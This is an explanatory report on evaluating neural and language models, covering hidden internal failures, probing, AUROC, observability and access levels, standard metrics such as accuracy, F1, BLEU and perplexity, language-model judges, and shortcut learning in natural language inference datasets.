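# Evaluating neural models beyond correct outputs: task metrics, hidden failures and ways to observe them

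## What is an internal failure, and when can it be observed?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts so that the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce text, while classifiers produce a label, such as "spam". People mostly evaluate both by running them on questions with known answers and counting how many they get right. This count doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, point out that two models can behave identically while one uses sound computation and the other a brittle rule of thumb. An internal failure is a fault in what a model represents or computes, whether or not its output is wrong.

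### From input to score

*Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) gives an example of translating an English request into SQL, a language for querying databases. A table called `backup` has one column, `website`, and the request asks for the url from the "safekeeping copy". Because the request uses synonyms, a model has to find the real names in the table's description, called its schema, to write the correct query, `SELECT website FROM backup`.

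A language model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At every position, each layer computes a new vector from the ones below it, mixing in information from other positions. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state, and its entries are activations. From the last hidden state the model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

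$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If `website` and `url` were the only candidates, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.27. The program picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw, appends it to the text and repeats. A classifier uses the probabilities to report a class and then stops.

To score the result, evaluators keep a test set apart from the training data. In the general form that Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, uses, a model $f$ has a score on each example, and its overall score is the expected value over the distribution $D$ of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$:

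$$s(f;D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,s(f(x);(x,y))\,]$$

The average over a finite test set estimates this quantity. For SQL, the simplest score is exact match, which is 1 if the generated query is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) gives two equivalent queries for active employees in the sales department that differ only in the order of the two conditions. If one is the reference, exact match gives the other a 0. The test-set estimate assumes that the model was not trained on the test examples, which, as Talwar notes, is hard to guarantee for models trained on much of the web.

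### Faulty computation, unused information, missing information

A model can output the correct query `SELECT website FROM backup` without using the schema. If most tables in its training data kept web addresses in a column named `website`, it can learn to translate "url" as `website` every time. That computation is faulty even when the query is correct, because it would also produce `website` for a table whose column is called `link`. Habibi and colleagues produced such a model by training it without schemas, although its exact-match score was already well below that of a matching model trained with them.

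An internal failure can leave no error in the individual answer. Lee and colleagues consider a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The Spanish noun needs a gender and the English sentence doesn't indicate one, so "El doctor" is a valid translation. The model may have used the masculine as the grammatical default, or it may have taken the profession as evidence that the doctor is a man, but the translation is the same in both cases.

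Suppose the model outputs `SELECT url FROM backup`, which is wrong. Its hidden states may still carry the name `website`, which some later step failed to use. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, measured how often something like this happens. Each of their prompts paired eight entities with eight obligations, added 64 random tokens and then asked for the obligation of one entity. They redrew the pairs for each prompt, so nothing memorised in training could help. They then trained a probe, a small classifier, to name the right obligation from the hidden state, and examined its answers only on the trials that the model got wrong. Guessing among the eight obligations in the prompt would succeed 12.5% of the time. Across the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, the probe beat that by an average of 19.6 percentage points (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6), so it recovered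 roughly a third of the answers that the models had missed. This average does not identify which individual errors had the right answer in the hidden state.

This pattern predates today's language models. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, describe a translation system in which a classifier could predict tense from the hidden states about 90% of the time, but the translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for multi-step computations, where the intermediate state contained a clear sign of corrupted input but neither the answer nor the stated confidence properly reflected it.

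A model can also produce the same wrong query with no trace of `website` anywhere inside it. The surrounding software may have cut off the schema because the prompt was too long. In that case, repairing the later layers would not help, and someone has to supply the missing information. This failure is external because the schema never reached the model. It would be internal if the schema had arrived and the early layers had failed to preserve it.

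A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, though, because a different kind of classifier might still find it. A linear probe, for example, finds only what a weighted sum of activations can pick out. On the weakest models in the obligation experiment, the probe did barely better than guessing. The information may have been missing, or it may have been stored in a form the probe could not read. As Belinkov and Glass stress, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

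### Measuring a detector with AUROC

A failure detector needs a signal that tends to be higher on failures than on successes, such as the improbability of the output or a value computed from the hidden states. The usual metric for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half.

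Suppose a detector assigns suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two wrong queries, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three right ones. There are six pairs of one failure and one success. The failure has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. Values below 0.5 mean that failures tend to get lower suspicion scores than successes. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) found values from 0.28 to 0.36 for the confidence that four families of models stated in words.

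AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can't be used to predict how many alarms will be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and an on-off alarm fires on 9 of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Its AUROC is 0.90, but 99 of its 108 alarms are false.

### Observability

Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes, defines precisely when measurements reveal a system's internal state. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the concept of observability around 1960. A system is observable if one can reconstruct its internal state from its measured outputs.

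A car moving along a straight road at constant speed makes a small example. Its state $x_t$ consists of a position $p$ and a velocity $v$. The state evolves by $x_{t+1}=Ax_t$, and an instrument reports $y_t=Cx_t$, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the instrument reports position, $C=(1\;\;0)$, the first two readings are $p$ and $p+v$. Subtracting the first from the second gives the velocity, so two readings determine the whole state. If it reports only velocity, $C=(0\;\;1)$, every reading is $v$, and no number of readings will locate the car. Kálmán's test for a system with $n$ state variables stacks the rows $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ into a matrix and checks whether its rank is $n$. For the car, the rank is 2 with the position sensor and 1 with the velocity sensor.

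The rank test does not apply directly to neural networks because they are not linear. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) developed a version for language models in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*. A single output word reveals very little about the model's internal state, since infinitely many final activation vectors would have produced it. But a standard language model has no memory apart from the text in its window, so someone with the model and the entire text can rerun it and reproduce every activation. This is no longer possible with a hidden system prompt (instructions from the operator that the user does not see), because several internal histories then fit the same visible text.

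So in the strict sense, an ordinary language model is observable to its owner but often not to its users. This is a weak requirement, however, because reproducing the activations yields thousands of numbers per token, with no labels to show which of them, if any, indicate that the model uses the schema.

Writers on language models therefore tend to use "observability" more loosely. Mason and Anand describe an observation model as a function $O$ from the system's internal state to what a supervisor can see. If $O$ maps two states to the same observation, no analysis of the observations can distinguish them. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a signal in the activations about the quality of a decision beyond what the output probabilities already reveal. In this report, observability has the general meaning of how well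 someone can infer the internal state from measurements.

### The argument from identical outputs

Suppose models $A$ and $B$ give the same output on each of $n$ test inputs. Any metric computed from those outputs and the reference answers $y_i$ is some function $M(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n);\,y_1,\dots,y_n)$. Since $f_A(x_i)=f_B(x_i)$ for every $i$, the two models get the same value of $M$. Whether two outputs are the same depends on what counts as an output. Two models that write the same text with different probabilities get the same exact-match score but may differ on a metric that uses the probabilities.

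It is easy to construct networks that have identical outputs but different hidden states. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights that compute $W_2W_1x$, where $W_1x$ is the hidden state. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden state from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$ but leaves the output the same for every input. This allows so much freedom that they could pick a solution whose hidden states, plotted as points, draw an elephant.

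For $Q$, algebra guarantees that the difference never changes an output, so it seems not to matter to a user of the finished network as long as nobody changes the weights. The SQL model has no such guarantee, and an evaluator has only a list of agreements on a finite test set. If two models disagree on a fraction $p$ of inputs, $n$ random test inputs will miss every disagreement with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% for $n=1000$ and $p=0.003$. A thousand straight agreements therefore rule out, at the customary 95% level, disagreement on more than about 0.3% of inputs. At a million queries a day, there could still be 3,000 disagreements daily.

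This is the favourable case, where the test inputs are fresh and come from the same source as the real queries. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues formally that input-output tests do not determine how a model behaves in conditions the evaluation rarely samples. Talwar proves that when test examples may have leaked into training, outputs on them give an accurate evaluation only if the real distribution is concentrated on a fairly small set of inputs. Some distributions are this concentrated. Passengers will ask a transit agency's chatbot "How much is a monthly pass?" again and again, and a memorised answer serves them as well as any other, so the objection largely holds there.

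A second reply is that two networks with the same outputs can respond differently when their weights change. Suppose two small networks both compute $6x$, the first with weights 2 and then 3, the second with 6 and then 1. If we add 0.1 to the last weight of each, the first computes $6.2x$ and the second $6.6x$. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that robustness to noise in the weights restricts the hidden states a network can have, whereas robustness to noise in the input does not.

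In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compare two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One was bred through an open-ended search and the other was trained conventionally. Varying weights changed the picture more coherently in the bred network than in the trained one. The researchers suspect that disorganised internal representations also hamper generalisation and later learning in large models, but this is conjecture, since their position paper is about networks that each draw a single image.

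Outputs are still useful, because this argument applies only to a fixed set of them. Testing a model on other inputs can reveal an internal difference. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) asks a model the same question with several versions of a database schema and compares the answers. A model that ignores column names would have trouble passing this test.

### Levels of access

How much an evaluator can find out depends on which parts of the model they can access. Each row below also includes everything in the rows above it.

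| Access | What the evaluator has | A use in the SQL example |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts and answers, sometimes written reasoning | Rename a column and check that the query follows |
| Probabilities | The probability or logit of each output token | Notice that `website` beat `url` by 0.51 to 0.49 |
| Activations | Hidden states for any input | Probe for the column name after a wrong answer |
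| Weights | The whole model, including the means to alter it | Swap the activation at the column name and see if the answer changes |

The common labels for access are black-box, grey-box and white-box, but people do not use them consistently. All agree that black-box means access to inputs and outputs only, but they define grey-box differently. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses it for access that adds something like the probability of the output. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also count a limited view of activations as grey-box, and reserve white-box for full access, including gradients and the ability to change internal states. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses grey-box for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system,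 but to nothing inside the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, at the top of the table, as typical of current third-party evaluations. Developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can work out architectural details, such as the size of the hidden states, from log-probabilities alone. They think developers could manage much of this risk by letting evaluators run tests on the developers' own servers. Public models don't have this restriction, since anyone with suitable hardware can inspect their internals. The 16 models in the obligation experiment were all public, with between 410 million and 14 billion weights.

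## What do accuracy, F1, BLEU and perplexity measure?

Accuracy, F1, BLEU and perplexity each summarise a model's performance on a test set in one number. Accuracy and F1 apply when an answer is clearly right or wrong. BLEU compares generated text, usually a translation, with a reference written by a person. Perplexity uses the probabilities a language model assigns to existing text, so an evaluator who sees only the model's answers cannot compute it.

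### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right. For SQL queries scored by exact match, it is the average of the zeros and ones. A classifier that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose a classifier looks for fractures in 1,000 X-rays, 10 of which show one, with these results:

| | Classifier reports a fracture | Classifier reports none |
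|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 8 true positives (TP) | 2 false negatives (FN) |
| No fracture | 24 false positives (FP) | 966 true negatives (TN) |

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}=\frac{8+966}{1000}=97.4\%$$

A program that reports "no fracture" for every X-ray gets 990 of the 1,000 right. Its accuracy is 99%, higher than the classifier's, even though it misses every fracture.

The useless program has higher accuracy because accuracy counts every error equally, and the program makes 10 errors while the classifier makes 26. Suppose missing a fracture is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm. The total harm is then $10c$ for the useless program and $2c+24$ for the classifier, so the classifier is better whenever $c$ is greater than 3. Accuracy amounts to setting $c=1$, which makes it a natural score for a multiple-choice exam, where one wrong answer is about as bad as another.

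Small differences in accuracy may be noise. A model that gets 80% of 1,000 independent questions right has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 percentage points on either side, so another model that scores 81% may not be better. Small test sets also exaggerate the differences that researchers do detect, according to *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024. The reference answers can also be wrong, and if 3% of them are, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%.

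Two models with the same accuracy can make different errors. If both answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, they may fail on the same 200 questions or on two entirely separate sets of 200. In the second case, exactly one model is right on 400 of the questions. Accuracy also counts a lucky guess and a confident correct answer equally, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

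### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of the positive cases that it finds:

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The fracture classifier has a precision of 8/32, or 0.25, so three out of four alarms are false. Its recall is 8/10, or 0.8. The program that never reports a fracture has a recall of 0. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

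$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The classifier's F1, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, is 0.38. F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low. A program that reports a fracture in every X-ray has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. The ordinary average of these is about 0.5, but the F1 is 0.02.

F1 goes back to C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 book on information retrieval, the study of searching document collections. For every query, a search engine correctly excludes millions of irrelevant documents, and counting each of these true negatives as a success would make any search engine look nearly perfect. F1 therefore leaves true negatives out. If a hospital adds 9,000 healthy X-rays to the test and the classifier correctly labels them all healthy, its accuracy rises to 99.7% while its F1 stays at 0.38.

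F1 depends on which class counts as positive because it leaves out true negatives. If "no fracture" is the positive class, the same 1,000 decisions have an F1 of 0.99. Some researchers report the average F1 over the classes, called macro F1, which is 0.68 here. A reported F1 is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they used.

F1 also depends on how common the positive cases are. Suppose the same classifier is run on a new test set in which half of the X-rays show fractures. If its recall is still 0.8 and it still flags 2.4% of healthy X-rays, its precision rises to 0.97 and its F1 to 0.88. F1 scores from test sets with different shares of positives are therefore not comparable.

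A more general formula allows recall to count $\beta$ times as much as precision:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

The classifier scores 0.56 with $\beta=2$ and 0.29 with $\beta=0.5$. F1 is a sensible default for finding rare items when misses and false alarms both matter and true negatives don't. Someone who knows how much harm each kind of error causes can calculate the total harm instead.

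The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four counts:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

MCC is 1 for perfect classification and around 0 for guessing, and swapping the two class labels does not change it. The fracture classifier scores 0.44. The Conference on Machine Translation, WMT (2026), uses MCC in a new competition for programs that detect whether a translated passage contains errors.

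### Complete failures behind an average F1

When a task has many correct answers, evaluators often compute F1 for each test item and then average the scores. If one model scores 0.34 on each of ten items and another scores 0.68 on five and 0 on the other five, both have a mean of 0.34, even though the second gives users nothing useful on half the items.

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, found a milder version of this pattern in 58 word puzzles from the New York Times. In each puzzle, the model must form as many words of four or more letters as possible from seven given letters, one of them compulsory. Precision is the share of a model's words that are on the official list, and recall is the share of the list that the model found. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the highest mean F1, 0.76. The best of the open-weight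 Qwen models reached 0.34. Its precision was nearly as high as GPT-5-mini's (0.80 against 0.89), but it found only 23% of the listed words, while GPT-5-mini found 68%.

Mean F1 also doesn't show how often a model fails completely. Even in their best settings, the Qwen models occasionally found no valid words for a puzzle, which makes F1 zero. GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. When the smallest Qwen model answered without first writing out its reasoning, it found no valid words in 88 of 174 attempts, and its mean F1 was about 0.05. A model that found one or two words in every puzzle would have about the same mean.

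F1 also gives very different kinds of errors equal weight. GPT-5-mini's false positives included 500 distinct words, at least 65% of which were real English words that the puzzle's editors had left off the list. For the Qwen models, the figure was 13%, and most of the rest were invented strings. A mean F1 also doesn't show which words a model misses. Across all settings, the models missed "data" 94% of the time, while 91% of human players, who could use hints, found it.

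Publishing the result for every item solves most of these problems. Dhar and colleagues list this among the remedies that earlier researchers proposed for scores that hide individual failures. In the ten-item example, even a count of the items with an F1 of zero would have distinguished the two models.

### BLEU

Exact match isn't very useful for translation, because a sentence usually has many correct translations. Researchers at IBM invented BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", in 2001 as a cheap substitute for human judges. It measures how much of a machine translation also appears in one or more human translations.

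BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, usually for $n$ from 1 to 4. According to Papineni et al. (2002), single-word matches reflect adequacy (whether the content is there), while longer matches reflect fluency. For each $n$, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

A translation of "the" repeated seven times would have perfect single-word precision against the reference "the cat is on the mat". To prevent this, BLEU clips the count, crediting a word or phrase at most as often as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice, so $p_1$ falls from 7/7 to 2/7.

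Precision alone would also favour very short translations. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length $c$ of the translation and the length $r$ of the reference:

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

Suppose the reference is "the patient should not take this drug with alcohol today". The fragment "the patient should not" has a precision of 1 for every $n$, but the brevity penalty reduces its BLEU to 0.22. The table compares two full sentences with the same reference.

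| Translation | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient should take this drug with alcohol today | 9/9 | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| today the patient must avoid alcohol while on this medicine | 5/10 | 1/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 1 | 0 |

The sentence that tells the patient to drink scores 0.67, because dropping "not" breaks only a few n-grams and shortens the text by one word. The correct paraphrase scores 0, because it shares no run of three words with the reference, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Evaluators often use smoothing, which replaces such zeros with small positive numbers. The default smoothing method in SacreBLEU, a widely used program for computing BLEU, raises the paraphrase's score to 0.11, which is still only about a sixth of the dangerous sentence's score.

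BLEU is meant for whole test sets, so these single sentences are a harsh test of it. It is usually computed by adding up the matches over all sentences before calculating the precisions, and with enough text the paraphrases will share some longer runs of words with their references. Papineni reports that this score correlates highly with human judgements. But a larger test set makes a missing "not" harder to detect from the score. If a system reproduces 999 ten-word references exactly and drops one "not" in the thousandth, its BLEU is 0.9997.

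The score also depends on choices unrelated to the translation. BLEU was designed for several references per sentence, since a second reference might contain "avoid alcohol", but most people use only one. Splitting "don't" into two words also produces a different score from keeping it whole. SacreBLEU was created largely to standardise how text is split.

BLEU is useful for comparing versions of one translation system on the same test set with the same settings. It takes very little computation and always gives the same result for the same text. A sudden drop in the score can be a sign of a fault, such as output in the wrong language. BLEU is much less useful for comparing two good systems that use different words, and it can't establish that an individual translation is safe to use.

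### Learned metrics and language models as judges

Several newer metrics still compare a translation with a reference but give credit for similar words. chrF matches runs of characters, so "drug" and "drugs" largely agree. BERTScore uses a pre-trained language model to convert the words of both texts into vectors and pairs the most similar ones, so "medicine" can match "drug". BERTScore would probably score the paraphrase well above zero, but if a translation omitted "not", nearly all the other words would still have a close match.

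Learned metrics are trained to predict human ratings. COMET, for example, is a pre-trained language model fine-tuned on translations that people rated in past WMT competitions. It predicts a translation's rating from the source sentence, the translation and a reference. A version called COMETKiwi needs no reference, so it can score translations of new text. A related metric, xCOMET, also marks the words it identifies as errors.

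An even simpler method is to ask a general-purpose language model for a score. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a judge of this kind, entered in the 2026 WMT competition. The prompt asks OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only to rate each passage, with no list of errors or justification required. Garland and Berger chose the prompt mainly by its AUROC on translations from earlier years. Sorting translations into acceptable and faulty also requires a threshold, and nobody knew which one would suit the 2026 human ratings. Among prompts with similar AUROC, they therefore preferred those whose MCC stayed high over a wide range of thresholds, even if another prompt had a slightly higher peak MCC. Scoring the official test data took 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens, far more computation than BLEU needs.

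WMT tests such metrics by comparing their scores with human judgements. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which annotators marked the errors in translations. For most of the 16 language pairs, they also scored each translation from 0 to 100, where 33 meant "flawed" and 66 "good". The organisers then tested 48 metrics and judges at the system level, checking whether each one ranked translation systems in the same order as the annotators, based on each system's full output. They also made this comparison at the segment level, using different translations of a single passage.

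Large language models came first at the system level but did worse on individual passages. The top three groups at the passage level contained chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 (another metric based on word vectors), which all rely on a reference and were not trained on human ratings. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs further analysis. People had rated only the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This selection may have helped metrics based on wording, but that is speculation. Results from the 2026 conference, on 28–29 October, will soon show whether the pattern holds.

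A judge can rank systems well but individual passages badly, because random errors cancel out when scores are averaged. If its scores are off by about 20 points on a typical passage, and these errors are independent, the average over 400 passages is off by only about 1 point. So a judge good enough to choose between two translation systems may still be a poor guide to whether one leaflet is correct. Averaging explains how both results can be true, but not why the simpler metrics did better on single passages.

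Biases push many scores in the same direction, so they do not cancel out in this way. Dhar and colleagues mention two that affect language models as judges. The first is position bias, where the order of two answers affects which one the judge prefers. Evaluators can detect it by presenting each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the judge picks the same answer twice. The other is verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, which swapping the order cannot remove. Another proposed remedy is to give the judge a reference answer for comparison. The review also notes that metrics can favour outputs that resemble those of the model they are built on, so a judge based on GPT might overrate GPT's translations.

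Language is another source of bias. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine translation metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality and found that the metrics' scores were not comparable across languages. Averages over several languages therefore did not match human judgement. The researchers propose rescaling each language's scores before averaging.

Some translation systems generate several translations and use a metric to choose the one with the highest predicted quality. If evaluators then rank the systems with a similar metric, these systems get credit for the metric's mistakes as well as for their own improvements. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) therefore warns that its automatic ranking may favour them, and says that the human ranking will replace it.

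Judges also miss many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared two automatic error detectors, the largest xCOMET model and a judge based on GPT-4o, with several groups of human annotators. The detectors found 33–44% of the errors that highly skilled professional translators had marked under a new procedure called RATE. They found 81–85% of the errors in WMT's annotations, but those annotations covered 21% of the errors marked under RATE. A metric can therefore agree well with its human reference and still miss most of the errors that more careful readers would find.

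WMT (2026) uses a version of F1 to score programs on locating translation errors. It gives partial credit when a marked passage overlaps with the correct one, and it weights a major error four times as heavily as a minor one. A missing "not" leaves no word in the translation to mark, so programs report omissions separately. Identifying specific errors comes closer to what a reader of the drug warning needs than an overall score does.

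Researchers who wrote deliberately difficult examples for WMT found that current metrics show systematic gender bias and can give good scores to fluent text with irrelevant content. Learned metrics and judges are now a better choice than BLEU for comparing strong systems, as long as evaluators check them against human ratings for the languages and texts being evaluated. Learned metrics and judges can also select doubtful passages for a person to read.

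### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text that someone else has written. An evaluator gives the model the text and records the probability of each token $x_t$ given all the tokens before it, $x_{<t}$. For a text of $N$ tokens, perplexity is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

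A model that gives every token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value. Frederick Jelinek and his colleagues at IBM introduced the measure in 1977 to describe the difficulty of speech recognition tasks.

Language models learn by minimising the average negative log-probability from which perplexity is calculated, so developers can track perplexity throughout training. It can reflect small improvements before any of the model's answers change, and calculating it requires no reference answers beyond the text itself. It is well suited to comparing successive versions of a model on the same text and detecting problems in training.

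Perplexity weights every token equally, although some tokens matter far more than others. Suppose a drug warning has 100 tokens, and a model gives 99 of them a probability of 0.5. The remaining token, "not", gets a probability of only 0.01. Raising that probability to 0.9 lowers the perplexity only from 2.08 to 1.99.

A second model could reach a perplexity of 1.99 without any improvement on "not", by giving each of the other 99 tokens a probability of 0.523 instead of 0.5. The two models would have the same perplexity, but if each picked its next token at random according to its probabilities, the first would write "not" at that point 90% of the time and the second 1% of the time.

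This arithmetic suggests that perplexity should predict task performance when a change improves predictions fairly evenly, because the decisive tokens will tend to improve along with the rest. Even improvement is plausible when developers train the same kind of model for longer on the same kind of data. It is less plausible when two models differ in their training data, or when developers have trained one further to follow instructions. Such training can make a model worse at predicting ordinary web pages while improving its answers to questions.

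Evaluators can reduce the problem by computing perplexity only over the tokens that matter. In the query `SELECT website FROM backup`, the column name is better evidence of whether the model understood the request than `SELECT` and `FROM` are. Even then, a token's probability alone does not determine whether it appears in the output. A program that always picks the most probable token will pick `website` at a probability of 0.45 if every alternative has less, but not if `url` has 0.5. For some questions, a direct test is simpler. Dhar and colleagues cite work that tests linguistic properties this way instead of relying on perplexity.

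Perplexity also does not measure how errors accumulate when a model writes its own answer. To compute perplexity, the evaluator gives the model the correct text before each token, but a model generating an answer has to continue from its own mistakes. Suppose a calculation takes 100 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99. Its perplexity is about 1.01, close to the perfect score of 1, but if the model samples the calculation from these probabilities, it will reproduce all 100 tokens only about 37% of the time. Some of the other versions may still reach the right result, but perplexity does not show how many.

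Comparing models from different developers raises a further difficulty, because they usually split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain sentence a total probability of $2^{-12}$. One splits it into four tokens and the other into six. Their perplexities are

$$2^{12/4}=8\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{12/6}=4$$

although both models predict the sentence equally well. The perplexity is lower for the model with more tokens because the same total is spread over more steps. To avoid this, researchers can divide by a quantity that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text. If the sentence takes up 24 bytes, both models need 12/24, or 0.5, bits per byte.

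Bits per byte makes the units comparable, but both models must also be given the same amount of preceding text, since more context usually makes the next token easier to predict. As with any test set, the text must not appear in either model's training data.

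## How can a high score on familiar data hide a failure?

Most test sets are in-distribution, meaning that evaluators draw them from the same source as the training data and in the same way. A high score on such a test is good evidence that the model will do well on future data of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it will do well on anything else. Sometimes the score is misleading even for familiar data, because the test items are faulty or the model saw them in training.

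### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on the test data but is not the rule the task's designers intended. The SQL model that turns "url" into `website` without reading the schema uses a shortcut. To expose a shortcut, evaluators need out-of-distribution data, which differs systematically from the training data, and the difference must make the shortcut fail.

Researchers have studied shortcuts most closely in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it or leaves it open. For SNLI, a large dataset from 2015, crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

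In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task can't be done without the premise, yet the classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. The classifier could do better because the crowd workers' wording gave clues to the labels. They often used words like "nobody" and "no" in contradictions, used general words like "animal" and "outdoors" in entailments, and wrote longer sentences for neutral hypotheses. The word "cat" pointed to a contradiction, probably because so many of the photos described in the premises showed dogs.

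Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into examples that this classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three models that read both sentences scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The model must have used more than clues in the hypothesis, since 72.7% is far above chance, but its overall score overstates how well it handles inference. Deleting the easy examples from the training data would not solve the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a clue for the other two labels.

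Hiding part of the input is an easy test, and it still reveals clues to the answer in newer data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) applied it to examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of crowd workers. Two classifiers trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 82% and 88% on GPT-4's examples, compared with 64% and 72% on SNLI. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain clues similar to those in the crowd workers' hypotheses, but more consistently.

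*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to examples a hypothesis-only model can already solve. The method raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points. A small gain is unsurprising even if the method works well, because the shortcut of relying on the hypothesis alone also raises accuracy on the SNLI test.

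Hiding the premise reveals clues in a dataset but not whether a particular model uses them. For that, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS. It targets three shortcuts that a model might use to conclude that a premise entails a hypothesis:

| Shortcut: the hypothesis follows if it is... | Premise | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
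| an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

HANS has 30,000 examples generated from templates, and the shortcuts give the right answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, a successor to SNLI that covers more kinds of text. One of them, Google's language model BERT, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. All four models were almost always right on HANS when the shortcut was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

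Crowd workers also made mistakes on a sample of HANS, but their errors did not follow the models' pattern. They averaged 76%, and did about equally well whether the shortcut gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

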